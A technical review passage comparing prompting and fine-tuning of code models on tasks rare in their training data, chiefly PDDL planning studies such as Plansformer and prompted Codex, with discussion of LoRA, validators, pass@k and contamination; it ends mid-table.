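# Prompting versus fine-tuning code models on tasks missing from their training data

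## What is compared, and what counts as success

A code model is a language model pretrained on a lot of source code. These models write decent Python largely because their training data contain so much of it. Other tasks have almost no examples in the data, such as writing in a programming language released last month or solving a planning problem in a formal notation that few programmers use. To get a code model to do such a task, a user can describe the task in the input without changing the model, which is prompting, or train the model further on worked examples, which is fine-tuning.

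An early comparison strongly favored fine-tuning over prompting. *Plansformer* (Pallagani, Muppasani and colleagues, 2022) fine-tuned a small code model, CodeT5, on planning problems. The fine-tuned model solved most of the test problems, while code models without that training solved almost none. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) only prompted general-purpose models, and the best of them solved more problems than the strongest conventional planning program in the test. How far these results conflict depends on what each group put in the prompt, what it counted as solving a problem, and whether planning was ever really missing from the training data.

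### What pretraining leaves in the model

During pretraining, the model receives the beginning of a file and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word, a piece of a word or a symbol). Training then adjusts the weights slightly to make the actual next token more likely. *Qwen2.5-Coder Technical Report* (Hui, Yang and colleagues, 2024) describes a fairly typical recipe. It uses public GitHub repositories created before February 2024, in 92 programming languages, and combines next-token prediction with fill-in-the-middle, where the model sees the code on both sides of a gap and predicts what belongs in it. CodeT5, the older model behind Plansformer, learned from only eight languages: Python, Java, JavaScript, PHP, Ruby, Go, C and C#.

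A model trained this way picks up the grammar of the languages it has met often, their idioms, and the connection between a comment and the code underneath. The effect can be large. GPT-3 solved none of the 164 short Python exercises that Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, wrote as a test. They trained GPT models on 159 GB of Python from GitHub, and the result, Codex, solved 28.8% with one attempt at each. (The paper's word for that step is fine-tuning. Since the data were raw code without task pairs, further pretraining is the better name.)

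The training objective measures how closely the model's predictions match the training text, token by token, and does not test whether the code works. Hui and colleagues ran their synthetic training programs and discarded those that would not execute, but this only filters the text the model learns to imitate.

When a task uses an unfamiliar notation, researchers hope that code models can apply what they learned from programming languages. The standard notation for planning problems is PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language. In *Understanding the Capabilities of Large Language Models for Automated Planning*, Pallagani, Muppasani and colleagues (2023) expected code models to benefit from PDDL's similarity to programming languages, citing its formal syntax, variables, functions and control structures. Including control structures seems generous, since a plan is usually a flat list of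 actions with no loops or branches. Training on Python probably helps a model follow a grammar more than it helps it find plans.

### Changing the input, changing the weights

The model's weights, together called θ, define a probability distribution p_θ(output | prompt, problem), and the model generates an answer by sampling from it.

Prompting holds θ fixed and changes only the prompt. A zero-shot prompt contains no solved examples and a few-shot prompt contains a few, but prompts with the same label can give the model different amounts of help. Pallagani and colleagues (2023) used a zero-shot prompt containing only the PDDL files that define the problem. *EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026), which tests models on deliberately odd programming languages, includes the language's full documentation in its zero-shot prompt. Corrêa and colleagues add two solved examples from other planning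 domains and a checklist of common mistakes. An agent, meaning a model that can run tools such as an interpreter and revise its work over many steps, still counts as prompting because θ stays fixed, but it gets far more outside help than any of these prompts provide.

Fine-tuning changes θ. The training data are pairs (x, y) of a problem and a correct answer, and full fine-tuning adjusts every weight to maximise

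```
sum over pairs (x, y) of:  sum over t of  log p_θ(y_t | x, y_1, ..., y_(t-1))
```

Fine-tuning applies next-token prediction to the answers. Pallagani and colleagues trained Plansformer on 14,400 examples per planning domain, each consisting of a problem and a shortest plan for it. The training objective includes no explanation of why a plan works. Training raises the probability of those plans, and whether the model also learns a general method has to be tested.

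Full fine-tuning of a big model is expensive, and every new task leaves behind another complete copy of the weights. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed a cheaper way, low-rank adaptation. Take one weight matrix W with d_out rows and d_in columns. LoRA freezes W and learns two thin matrices, B with r columns and A with r rows, so that the layer uses

```
W' = W + (α/r) BA
```

in place of W. The rank r is a small number, often 16 or less, and α is a fixed scaling constant. Training starts with B at zero, so W' equals W at first and the model begins exactly where pretraining left it. Afterwards one can add the product into W, and the adapted model runs as fast as the original.

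LoRA trains far fewer weights than full fine-tuning. In the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder, the matrix that produces the queries in each attention layer is 5,120 × 5,120 (the layer has 40 query heads of size 128, and 40 × 128 = 5,120), or 26,214,400 weights. LoRA instead trains r(d_in + d_out) weights (*Bayesian-LoRA*, 2026). At rank r = 16, this comes to 16 × 10,240 = 163,840, or one trainable weight for every 160 in the full matrix. Hu and colleagues found that LoRA matched or outperformed full fine-tuning on models up to GPT-3, and took this as a sign that adapting a model needs only a low-rank change. Their tasks included turning English questions into SQL, but SQL was already familiar to GPT-3. It is less clear whether so small a change is enough for a notation that barely appears in the model's training data.

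Further pretraining continues next-token training on raw code and documentation from the new domain. It doesn't need problem-answer pairs, so it can use material that fine-tuning has to discard, such as functions without descriptions. In *No Resource, No Benchmarks, No Problem?*, Giagnorio, Martin-Lopez and Bavota (2026) tried to teach models two new programming languages. For one of them, they had 28.3 million tokens for further pretraining and 3.6 million for fine-tuning. They used LoRA for both methods, with r = 16 and α = 32. LoRA is a way of parametrising a change in the weights and can be used with either kind of training data, so it is not an alternative to further pretraining.

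Reinforcement learning with a checker requires no example answers. The model writes its own attempts at a problem, a program scores each attempt, and training makes the high-scoring ones more probable. Formally, training maximises the expected score of an output drawn from p_θ. This suits planning and programming, where checkers exist, but there is nothing to reinforce if every attempt scores zero. It also makes prompting and fine-tuning harder to compare. Corrêa and colleagues suggest that GPT-5's large improvement over GPT-4.1 in planning likely comes from specific training on problems that require reasoning. If so, a good prompted result in 2025 is partly due to weight changes that the developer made beforehand.

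The two methods also require different access to the model. Prompting works on any model with a text interface, while fine-tuning needs access to the weights or a vendor willing to do it. Pallagani and colleagues chose CodeT5 because Codex was not publicly available. A study can easily end up comparing a prompted large closed model to a fine-tuned small open one, in which case the method is only one of several differences between them.

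### Well-formed, correct, optimal

Output in a formal language is well-formed if it follows the grammar, correct if it does the job, and optimal if no other correct output is more efficient. A small planning problem shows how much these three standards can differ.

A PDDL problem comes in two files. The domain file defines the available actions, each with preconditions (what must hold before the action) and effects (what the action makes true or false). The problem file lists the objects, the initial state and the goal. In Blocksworld, a toy domain that planning researchers have used for decades, a hand moves one block at a time. It can pick-up a block from the table, put-down the block it holds, stack that block on another, or unstack a block from the one below. In PDDL, pick-up looks like this:

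```
(:action pick-up
  :parameters (?x)
  :precondition (and (clear ?x) (ontable ?x) (handempty))
  :effect (and (holding ?x) (not (ontable ?x))
               (not (clear ?x)) (not (handempty))))
```

"Clear" means that nothing sits on the block. Now let C sit on A, with A and B on the table, and ask for a tower with A on B and B on C:

```
(:objects a b c)
(:init (on c a) (ontable a) (ontable b)
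       (clear b) (clear c) (handempty))
(:goal (and (on a b) (on b c)))
```

Here are three candidate plans.

| Step | Well-formed but wrong | Correct | Optimal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | pick-up A | unstack C from A | unstack C from A |
| 2 | stack A on B | stack C on B | put-down C |
| 3 | pick-up B | unstack C from B | pick-up B |
| 4 | stack B on C | put-down C | stack B on C |
| 5 | | pick-up B | pick-up A |
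| 6 | | stack B on C | stack A on B |
| 7 | | pick-up A | |
| 8 | | stack A on B | |

The four-action plan is well-formed, since every line names a real action with the right number of blocks. It also looks sensible because it takes the two parts of the goal in the order the problem file lists them. But it fails immediately because pick-up A requires A to be clear, and C is on top of it. The eight-action plan reaches the goal and is correct, but it wastes two actions by putting C on B and then moving it to the table before building the tower. The six-action plan avoids this detour. No plan can be shorter, because C has to come off A, A and B both have to move into place, and each of these moves takes one action to lift the block and one to set it down.

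A validator does this checking mechanically. Most planning research relies on the one described in *VAL* (Howey, Long and Fox, 2004), which was first built for the International Planning Competition. For a plain sequence of actions like these, VAL starts from the initial state and takes the actions in turn. It tests each action's preconditions in the current state and, if they hold, removes and adds the facts listed under the effects to get the next state. The plan is valid if every action passes and the goal holds at the end. VAL would reject the four-action plan at step one and accept the other two. Some researchers write their own checker on the same pattern, such as the one in *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* (2026), which parses the actions and then runs the same tests of preconditions and goal.

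That definition of validity ignores plan cost, so scoring optimality requires a known minimum. In *Plansformer*, Pallagani and colleagues say that VAL checks optimality as well as validity, but the minimum has to come from another source. They could take it from their reference plans, which Fast Downward, a conventional planner, generated with a search method that guarantees a shortest plan. Corrêa and colleagues accept any valid plan, optimal or not, which planning researchers call satisficing.

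This is a big concession in Blocksworld, because a correct plan is always easy to find by laying every block on the table and then building the goal from the bottom up. Corrêa and colleagues inspected the written reasoning of Gemini 3.1 Pro, a Google model, and found that it often used this method. The method happens to give the optimal six-action plan for the three-block problem above, but when half a tower is already right, it takes unnecessary actions to remove blocks and put them back.

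For programs, well-formed means that the code parses. The nearest thing to optimal is the fastest or shortest program, and there is usually no proven minimum to measure against. The standard score for correctness is pass@1, the share of problems that a single attempt solves, where solving means passing every test. Chen and colleagues define a more general pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts passes. They draw n samples per problem, count the number c that pass, and average over problems the quantity

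```
1 - C(n-c, k) / C(n, k)
```

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items out of n. For k = 1 this reduces to c/n. If 3 out of 10 samples pass, pass@1 is 30% but pass@5 is already about 92%, so scores with different k are not comparable. Codex itself went from 28.8% at one attempt to 70.2% at a hundred. There is no partial credit in pass@1. A program that passes three tests out of four counts as a failure, and for that reason Giagnorio and colleagues also report the share of tests passed.

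A program can pass its tests and still be incorrect, because it also has to work on inputs the tests don't cover. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (2023) added 80 times as many tests to Chen and colleagues' exercises and fixed some faulty reference solutions, and pass@1 fell by up to 19.3%. A plan starts from one given state, so a single run shows whether it is correct. Reported success is therefore stronger evidence of correctness for plans than for programs.

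Comparing an answer's text with a reference answer doesn't show whether the answer works. BLEU, a score from machine translation, measures how many short word sequences the two share. Chen and colleagues found that wrong programs often had higher BLEU scores than right ones. In *Plansformer*, Codex had the second-highest scores on this kind of overlap, but only 0.15% of its plans were valid.

The point at which an output fails also suggests why it fails. A model that cannot follow the grammar has probably not learned the notation. If it writes grammatical plans that fail at the first step, more explanation of the notation is unlikely to help. Giagnorio and colleagues separate syntactic from semantic errors for this purpose, and Sharma and Chopra sort failed programs into those that do not compile, those that crash, and those that run but print the wrong output.

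### How anyone knows that a task was absent

Proving that a task was absent from a model's training data requires searching that data, which developers of closed models do not publish. Sharma and Chopra acknowledge this and, like most other researchers, rely on public proxies.

A language that came out after a model's training cutoff should not be in its training data, so dates are the most intuitive proxy for absence. Giagnorio and colleagues chose Gleam and MoonBit partly for this reason. But public code tends to appear before a language's stable release, and GitHub had 560 Gleam repositories before March 2024, the latest known cutoff among their models. They could find no official cutoff for the Qwen 3 models.

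Repository counts are cruder. Sharma and Chopra counted GitHub topic tags and found 684,596 for Python, 2,028 for Brainfuck (a language with eight one-character commands) and 11 for Shakespeare, whose programs read like plays. Tags undercount because many owners never tag their repositories. Sharma and Chopra argue that the undercount is uniform, so the ratios are sound, but that seems optimistic. Giagnorio and colleagues count 21.5 million Python repositories, about 31 times the number of tags, and there is no particular reason to expect the same factor for a hobbyist language. The true gap could be wider or narrower than the gap in tags, depending on whether hobbyists tag their repositories more or less often than Python programmers do. Repository counts also leave out tutorials and forum posts, and with 2,028 tagged repositories, Brainfuck code is scarce but not absent.

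Another approach is to disguise a known task. Corrêa and colleagues replaced every action, predicate and object name in their planning problems with random strings, which makes no difference to a conventional planner. But the structure stays the same, and a model may recognise it. In its reasoning traces, Gemini 3.1 Pro still identified four of the eight domains, including Blocksworld. Corrêa and colleagues reply that recall cannot fully explain its performance, because on the four domains it did not identify, it solved only seven fewer tasks in total than with the original names. This is a good argument, but it assumes the traces are complete, and a model could use a familiar structure without naming it. Another drawback of renaming as a test of novelty is that it removes meaning that would help with a task that really was new.

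Researchers can also write new problems. Chen and colleagues wrote their 164 exercises by hand because GitHub already contained solutions to many existing ones, including more than ten repositories of answers to problems from the competition site Codeforces. Corrêa and colleagues generated 45 new tasks for each domain. New problems guard against memorised answers, but even a new Blocksworld problem belongs to a kind of task that may be common in the training data. The protection also weakens after a benchmark is published, because its problems can end up in the next model's training data.

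The early planning studies had little evidence that their task was missing from the training data. Pallagani and colleagues (2023) expected models without fine-tuning to do poorly because most of them had not been trained on PDDL specifications, but their paper lists the architecture of its two OpenAI models as unavailable. The assumption has decent support for CodeT5, since PDDL is not among its eight languages, but much less for the closed models. PDDL dates from 1998, and Planning.Wiki, a reference site for the field, links to publicly available PDDL domains. The code that Chen and colleagues collected for Codex was all Python, which would leave out PDDL files, but Codex was built on GPT-3, which had its own text data, and GitHub's Copilot ran on a distinct production version. The absence of PDDL was therefore an assumption, and the prompted models may have failed on a rare task instead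 of a missing one. That makes their failures weaker evidence about truly new tasks. If the models had been trained on some PDDL, the failures would be better evidence that a model can be trained on a notation and still be unable to plan in it.

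## The first direct comparisons: planning problems

Plansformer's lopsided result came from a project meant to show that a language model could learn to imitate a conventional planner, rather than to compare prompting with fine-tuning. Pallagani and colleagues ran Codex and three other models on the same problems for comparison. They put a lot of work into Plansformer's training data but don't describe how they prompted Codex, except to say that they used its default settings.

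### Plansformer

The experiment used four planning domains. Blocksworld had 2 to 5 blocks. In Towers of Hanoi, the planner moves 2 to 5 disks between three pegs and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. In Grippers, robots carry balls between rooms, and in Driverlog, drivers use trucks to deliver packages. For each domain, Pallagani and colleagues generated 18,000 problems and had Fast Downward find a shortest plan for each. The average plan had 9 actions in Blocksworld and Grippers, 10 in Driverlog and 12 in Hanoi. They trained on 14,400 of the problems, tested on the other 3,600, and averaged the results over five such random splits.

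Plansformer takes as input a single compact text instead of the two PDDL files. The text contains the goal, the initial state, and the preconditions and effects of every action, with special tokens marking where each part begins. This format leaves out the separate lists of objects and predicates and keeps the problem within the model's 512-token input limit. Training went through the data three times.

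| Model | Correct plans (%) | Optimal plans (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Codex | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| GPT-2 | 0 | 0 |
| T5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| CodeT5, before fine-tuning | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Plansformer, average | 83.64 | 73.27 |
| Plansformer, Blocksworld | 90.04 | 88.44 |
| Plansformer, Hanoi | 84.97 | 82.58 |
| Plansformer, Grippers | 82.97 | 69.47 |
| Plansformer, Driverlog | 76.56 | 52.61 |

Codex's 0.15% amounts to about 22 correct plans for 14,400 problems.

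Plansformer is four models, one per domain, and 83.64% is their average. Using separate models made little difference. When Pallagani and colleagues trained a single model on all four domains, it solved 95.83% of the problems in Blocksworld, 79.25% in Hanoi, 78.44% in Grippers and 63.03% in Driverlog, an average of about 79%.

Pallagani and colleagues write that 90.04% of Plansformer's Blocksworld plans were valid, "out of which 88.44% are optimal". The second figure appears to be a share of all test problems, although the wording suggests a share of the valid plans. They also describe a 20% difference between valid and optimal plans in Driverlog, which only fits if both figures are shares of all test problems. On that reading, about 98% of Plansformer's valid Blocksworld plans were as short as possible, but only about 69% of its valid Driverlog plans were.

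They also found Plansformer much faster than Fast Downward, at 0.06 seconds per problem against 10.28. But Fast Downward had the harder task, because it was searching for plans guaranteed to be the shortest, while Plansformer doesn't guarantee that its plans are the shortest or even that they work.

Although the two CodeT5 results, 0.6% before fine-tuning and 83.64% after, come from the same network, they don't compare prompting with fine-tuning. CodeT5's pretraining taught it to fill in masked pieces of code, so there was little reason to expect it to follow a request for a plan. In one example, the correct plan was to unstack block b4 from b3 and put it down. The untuned model wrote "b4 b3, put-down b4", which is the right plan without its first word, and then carried on with fragments of the action definitions. Fine-tuning probably taught it, in part, just how to start and when to stop.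 The decoding settings may also have hurt its results. For every model except Codex, Pallagani and colleagues used a repetition penalty, which makes tokens less likely once the model has written them. That is an odd choice for plans, which have to repeat the same few action names.

### Did Codex write well-formed plans?

People often describe Codex's plans here as looking right but not working. Pallagani and colleagues' evidence that they looked right is their text overlap with reference plans, measured with BLEU and ROUGE-L. ROUGE-L finds the longest series of words that appears in the same order in the model's output and the reference plan, with gaps allowed. Recall is the length of that series divided by the length of the reference, and precision is its length divided by the length of the output. Codex scored 0.72 on ROUGE-L recall, 0.52 on ROUGE-L precision and 0.36 on BLEU, while Plansformer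 scored 0.93, 0.93 and 0.89.

A plan that can't be executed can still score well on ROUGE-L. Deleting the second action, put-down C, from the six-action plan for the three-block problem in the previous section leaves such a plan. Counting action names and block names as words, it keeps 13 of the reference's 15 words in the right order, so its ROUGE-L recall is 13/15, or 0.87, and its precision is 1. VAL would reject it at the new second action, pick-up B, because that action requires an empty hand and the hand is still holding C.

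High overlap doesn't prove good grammar, since a jumble of familiar action and block names can share a long series of words with the reference plan. Codex's ratio of recall to precision suggests that its outputs were about 40% longer than the reference plans, so it may often have kept writing after the plan should have ended. The scores don't show whether the extra words were actions.

Pallagani and colleagues also sorted the incorrect outputs into "failed" plans, whose actions are in an impossible order, and "incomplete/wrong" plans, whose order is partially correct. They labelled 99.85% of Codex's outputs "failed", but the labels are too unreliable to show that Codex wrote real actions in impossible orders. All of GPT-2's outputs are labelled incomplete, even though its sample answer to a Blocksworld problem is a list of directions such as left, right, up and down. The labels for Plansformer's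 own errors are also inconsistent. Nearly all of them are incomplete in the main table of the 2022 paper, but nearly all are failed in its supplement. *Plansformer Tool*, a short 2023 demonstration paper by Pallagani, Muppasani and colleagues, again labels them failed.

### Codex with two examples

Somewhat better evidence comes from *PDDL Planning with Pretrained Large Language Models* (Silver, Hariprasad and colleagues, 2022), which appeared shortly before Plansformer. The researchers prompted code-davinci-002, a version of Codex, on 18 planning domains and read the plans it wrote. They found that gross syntax errors were very rare, but that Codex commonly chose the wrong action or the wrong objects. They give no count, and their prompts included solved examples whose format Codex could copy, so this doesn't settle what Codex wrote in Pallagani and colleagues' test. It does show that Codex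 could write well-formed but wrong plans when it had a pattern to follow.

Their prompt contained only two small problems from the domain with their solutions, followed by the new problem, all in PDDL. It did not include the action definitions, so Codex had to guess each action's preconditions and effects from its name and the two solutions. Silver and colleagues tried adding the definitions in preliminary experiments and saw no clear improvement.

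With ten test problems per domain, Codex solved 17.2% on average. Nearly all of its successes came from three domains. It solved every problem in Gripper and Movie, and 80% in Dressed, a new domain about getting people dressed for events. It solved nothing in 13 of the 18 domains, including Blocksworld. Silver and colleagues then tried replacing each illegal action with the most similar legal one as Codex wrote the plan. This raised the average to 22.2% and Dressed to 100%, but the corrections came from a program with the rules built in, not from Codex.

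Codex's successes were uneven across domains. Every Gripper problem can be solved by repeating the same cycle of two picks, a move and two drops, even the largest, which had 26 balls and needed 77 actions. Two examples are enough to show the cycle, and Codex only had to continue it. Blocksworld has no such cycle, and Silver and colleagues noticed that Codex struggled with the need to build towers from the bottom up.

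They also replaced the names of actions, predicates, objects and types with random common English words. Success on Gripper barely changed, at 98%, but it fell from 80% to zero on Dressed and from 100% to 8% on Movie. Codex had apparently solved the dressing problems by drawing on what the words meant rather than by working out a plan from the formal rules.

Silver and colleagues' results also bear on whether PDDL was missing from Codex's training data. Given the beginning of the Blocksworld domain file, Codex completed the rest, a strong indication that it had seen the file in training. Dressed could not have been in the data, because they wrote it after Codex's pretraining. Codex nevertheless did well on Dressed and failed all ten Blocksworld problems, so unfamiliarity with the notation evidently did not cause the Blocksworld failures. Ten problems is a small test, however. A model that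 solves a quarter of all problems would still fail ten in a row about 6% of the time.

Silver and colleagues were more optimistic about prompting than Pallagani and colleagues, in large part because the two groups chose different domains. Among 18 domains, a few are bound to suit a model that is good at continuing patterns, and a study restricted to Blocksworld, Hanoi and Driverlog would have missed them.

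### The six-domain follow-up

In their 2023 follow-up, Pallagani and colleagues set out to compare prompting and fine-tuning. They added two domains: Ferry, in which a boat carries cars between locations, and Miconic, in which a lift carries passengers between floors. They grouped the six domains by difficulty, based on the number of possible states and the number of actions available in each state. Ferry and Blocksworld were easy, Miconic and Hanoi medium, and Grippers and Driverlog hard. They again generated 18,000 problems per domain, tested on 3,600 and averaged the results over five runs.

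They prompted two OpenAI models, code-davinci-02 and text-davinci-03. Both derive from GPT-3, but only the first had code listed in its pretraining. The zero-shot prompt contained PDDL files, and the few-shot prompt added "a few samples" from the same domain with their plans. They fine-tuned two code models, CodeT5 with 220 million weights and CodeGen with 350 million, and the general-purpose text model T5, which also has 220 million.

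| Model and method | Correct: easy / medium / hard (%) | Optimal: easy / medium / hard (%) |
|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-03, zero-shot | 8.78 / 6.43 / 0 | 3.92 / 0 / 0 |
| text-davinci-03, few-shot | 10.82 / 6.90 / 3.31 | 7.23 / 2.84 / 1.21 |
| code-davinci-02, zero-shot | 17.42 / 11.77 / 4.38 | 8.23 / 6.11 / 1.84 |
| code-davinci-02, few-shot | 23.52 / 17.48 / 11.89 | 17.57 / 8.85 / 4.69 |
| T5, fine-tuned | 0.11 / 0 / 1.16 | 0.11 / 0 / 0.36 |
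| CodeGen, fine-tuned | 37.95 / 23.74 / 9.83 | 35.33 / 11.67 / 1.92 |
| CodeT5, fine-tuned | 97.57 / 92.46 / 89.54 | 86.21 / 90.36 / 66.71 |

A few examples in the prompt raised code-davinci-02's score by roughly six to eight points in each class. In the easy domains, they also raised the share of its correct plans that were optimal from just under half to about three quarters, perhaps because the example plans were optimal. The best prompted result was still about 74 points below fine-tuned CodeT5 in the easy domains and 78 points below in the hard ones.

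The results of fine-tuning depended on the model. T5 learned almost nothing from the same training problems. CodeGen did better than the prompted models in the easy and medium domains, but in the hard domains it solved only 9.83% of problems, less than code-davinci-02 solved with a few examples and no fine-tuning. If Pallagani and colleagues had fine-tuned only CodeGen, they might have concluded that prompting and fine-tuning were about equally bad at hard planning problems.

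### Why CodeGen did badly

Pallagani and colleagues blame CodeGen's lack of an encoder, which they suggest made it harder for the model to understand and represent the problem. CodeT5 has an encoder that processes the whole problem, so each token's representation can depend on the tokens before and after it, and a decoder that writes the plan. CodeGen has only a decoder, where each token's representation depends on earlier tokens alone. They add that CodeT5's pretraining included recovering masked identifiers such as variable names, which could help it keep track of actions and objects.

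The first explanation looks doubtful given the results in the paper's own table. T5 has an encoder and a decoder, just like CodeT5, but it did far worse than CodeGen, so having an encoder is not enough.

Later work shows that it isn't necessary either. In *Learning General Policies for Planning through GPT Models*, Rossetti, Tummolo and colleagues (2024) trained PlanGPT, a decoder-only model in the style of GPT-2, from scratch. Abdelkader, Fiorino and Pellier (2026) tested it on problems from planning competitions in *A complementary study on PlanGPT*. It solved 100% in Blocksworld, 80% in Driverlog and 43% in Logistics, and averaged 79% over seven domains. Fast Downward solved 88% of the same problems using a fast greedy search that accepts any correct plan. In *A Close Look At World Model Recovery In Supervised Fine-Tuned LLM Planners* (2026), Gemma 2, a decoder-only model with 9 billion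 weights, was fine-tuned with LoRA and produced correct plans for 99.2% of new Blocksworld and Logistics problems similar to those in its training data.

One early result fits the encoder explanation better. Arora and Kambhampati (2023), in *Learning and Leveraging Verifiers to Improve Planning Capabilities of Pre-trained Language Models*, fine-tuned GPT-2 on planning and found that it still performed poorly because its plans violated action preconditions. But PlanGPT has much the same architecture as GPT-2, so the architecture can't be the whole problem. PlanGPT had 70,000 training problems per domain, usually with several plans for each, and a vocabulary in which every action and object name is a single token. CodeGen had a general-purpose tokenizer and, if the follow-up kept Plansformer's split, 14,400 problems. Gemma 2 is about 26 times the size of CodeGen. Any of these differences could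 matter more than the encoder, and so could a training recipe that happened to suit CodeT5.

PlanGPT, which had no pretraining on code or anything else, also weakens the idea that a planner has to begin as a code model. Pretraining on code may still reduce the number of planning examples a model needs. The evidence is the gap between T5 and CodeT5, but T5's results are inconsistent. In the supplement to the 2022 paper, fine-tuned T5 solved 32% of Blocksworld problems and CodeT5 solved 90% with the same data and settings. In the follow-up, T5 averaged 0.11% over Blocksworld and Ferry, though solving 32% in Blocksworld alone would have put the average at 16% or higher. Something probably went wrong with T5's training in 2023, so the 2022 results are the fairer estimate of what code pretraining contributed.

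### What else differed between the two methods

Model size can't explain Plansformer's advantage, since Pallagani and colleagues list Codex at 12 billion weights, more than 50 times as many as CodeT5.

A more serious problem is that Plansformer learned from 14,400 solved problems per domain, while the prompted models got a handful or none. Some of this imbalance was unavoidable in 2022. Silver and colleagues' version of Codex could handle only 4,096 tokens of prompt and answer together, and when they tried more than two examples, the results got worse because the text no longer fitted. Being able to use more examples than fit in a prompt is arguably a practical advantage of fine-tuning. But because the experiment compares thousands of examples with a few, we can't tell how much of the gap comes from changing the weights.

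The test problems also favored the fine-tuned models, because they came from the same generators as the training problems and had the same range of sizes. In Hanoi this range is surprisingly small. Each disk can be on any of three pegs, and disks on the same peg must lie in order of size, so n disks have 3ⁿ possible arrangements. A problem is a pair of different arrangements, a start and a goal. For 2 to 5 disks this gives

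```
9×8 + 27×26 + 81×80 + 243×242 = 66,060
```

possible problems. If all the generated problems were distinct, Plansformer trained on more than a fifth of every Hanoi problem that its test could contain. The test problems were new, but many of them must have been close neighbours of training problems, differing perhaps in the position of one disk. A high score under these conditions shows that the model can fill in gaps between examples it has seen. Longer plans, renamed objects and unfamiliar domains are much harder for it, and code-davinci-02 doesn't get past the unfamiliar domains either.

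The follow-up also used raw PDDL for prompting but the compact format for fine-tuning, and format can matter a great deal. In *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023), Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues gave GPT-4 the same 600 Blocksworld problems in plain English and in PDDL. Without examples, it solved 210 in English and 106 in PDDL. Adding an example made little difference in English and lowered the PDDL score to 75. Wording can matter too. In *Exploring and Benchmarking the Planning Capabilities of Large Language Models* (2024), replacing "My plan is as follows" with a request for the plan in plain text without formatting improved the results of Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro.

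However, better prompts could only help the models of the time so much. Valmeekam and colleagues tried an elaborate prompt that showed GPT-4 how to write down the state before and after each action and justify every step. It solved 214 problems instead of 206. The models they tested used only actions from the domain description, which supports the view that the output was mostly well-formed. But when Valmeekam and colleagues checked GPT-4's plans without any preconditions, and without letting any action make a fact false, about 39% still did not reach the goal. Those plans were missing necessary actions, so reordering could not have fixed them.

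The prompted scores differed widely even between Pallagani and colleagues' own papers, which is the clearest sign that they are fragile. Without examples, Codex solved 0.15% of problems in 2022, and code-davinci-02 solved 17.42% of those in the easy domains in 2023, a more than hundredfold increase. The change of domains could explain some of this increase, but not all. Grippers and Driverlog made up half of the 2022 test and all of the hard class in 2023. Even if every correct plan that Codex wrote in 2022 was for one of those two domains, it solved at most 0.3% of their problems, compared with 4.38% in 2023. The remaining difference may come from a newer version of the model, a better prompt or more forgiving extraction of the plan from the answer. Without a description of the 2022 prompt, nobody can tell which. The 0.15% is therefore a poor estimate of what Codex could do, and the 2023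 figures deserve more weight.

Even the 2023 figures depend heavily on the exact problems. If few-shot prompting had matched Silver and colleagues' 100% in Gripper, the hard class would have averaged at least 50%, but it averaged 11.89%. The two domains have similar names but very different problems. Silver and colleagues' problems all follow one repeating cycle, while the Grippers problems in the Plansformer data have three to five robots and up to four rooms.

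Pallagani and colleagues concluded in 2023 that fine-tuning is the superior approach for planning, but said the question needed more extensive research. A fairer test would prompt and fine-tune the same model. Valmeekam and colleagues did this on a small scale with GPT-3. With one example in the prompt, it solved 6 of 600 Blocksworld problems. After they fine-tuned it on 800 other problems, with 200 more held back for validation, it solved 122. They took this as evidence that fine-tuning has a limited impact, since 20% is still a poor score on problems that most people can solve. However, the fine-tuned score was about 20 times the prompted score, and GPT-3 was trained on only about one eighteenth as many problems as each Plansformer model. *Unlocking Large Language Model's Planning Capabilities with Maximum Diversity Fine-tuning* (2024) also compared the same models before and after fine-tuning,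 and found that they improved substantially with as few as 100 training examples.

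## Fine-tuned planners outside their training data

Plansformer's high scores could mean that it learned to plan, or only what plans for blocks named b1 to b5 usually look like. Tests on longer plans, new object names and new domains can distinguish between these explanations. Pallagani and colleagues ran all three in their 2023 follow-up, which compared fine-tuned CodeT5 with few-shot prompting of code-davinci-02.

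### Longer plans

Pallagani and colleagues gave both models ten problems from each difficulty class whose plan lengths fell outside the training range. They scored the answers by degree of correctness, the share of goal conditions that a plan achieves. If the goal is A on B and B on C, a plan that only puts B on C scores 0.5.

On problems that required longer plans than the familiar ones, the fine-tuned CodeT5's average score fell by about half, from about 0.96 to 0.46. The prompted code-davinci-02's fell by about nine tenths, from about 0.39 to 0.04. However, a plan that achieves 46% of its goals is still a failed plan. Pallagani and colleagues write that CodeT5 generalised to longer plans "to some extent" but don't report how many of its plans worked. Code-davinci-02 produced one correct plan, and neither model produced an optimal one.

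Huang, Lipovetzky and Cohn (2024) ran a much larger test in *Chasing Progress, Not Perfection*. They fine-tuned Qwen2-7B, an open general-purpose model, on eight domains described in English, with 4,000 problems per domain and plans of 3 to 16 actions. The model solved 98.5% to 100% of new problems in every domain when the plans were in that range, but only 34.8% on average when the plans had 17 to 32 actions. In Blocksworld, its success rate fell from 98.5% to 13.5%.

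The model did best on long problems in Childsnack, where the task is to make and serve sandwiches to children, some of whom have allergies. It solved 66% of them. The children can be served in any order, so a longer plan mostly repeats the same steps. The model handled the allergies well, but when there were more children than in its training problems, it often left several of them out.

Huang and colleagues also supplied the first 15 correct actions of each long plan, so that the model only had to write an ending of familiar length. It still did much worse than on short problems. The largest improvement, from 23.8% to 54.2%, came from a version trained to write out the remaining goal, the number of steps left and each action's preconditions and effects. Without the supplied actions, counting the remaining steps probably hurt this version, because its estimates tended to stay within the range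 of plan lengths in the training data.

### Renamed objects

Next, Pallagani and colleagues changed only the names of the objects in their test problems. In some runs they also used a symbol table to translate the new names into names from the training data.

| Model and object names | Correct without table: easy / medium / hard (%) | Correct with table: easy / medium / hard (%) |
|---|---|---|
| CodeT5, one digit | 47.12 / 42.74 / 39.58 | 97.52 / 92.46 / 89.12 |
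| CodeT5, two characters | 66.01 / 61.98 / 55.17 | 97.52 / 92.46 / 89.12 |
| CodeT5, three letters | 11.82 / 4.92 / 0.17 | 97.52 / 92.46 / 89.12 |
| code-davinci-02, any of these | 23.52 / 17.48 / 11.89 | 23.52 / 17.48 / 11.89 |

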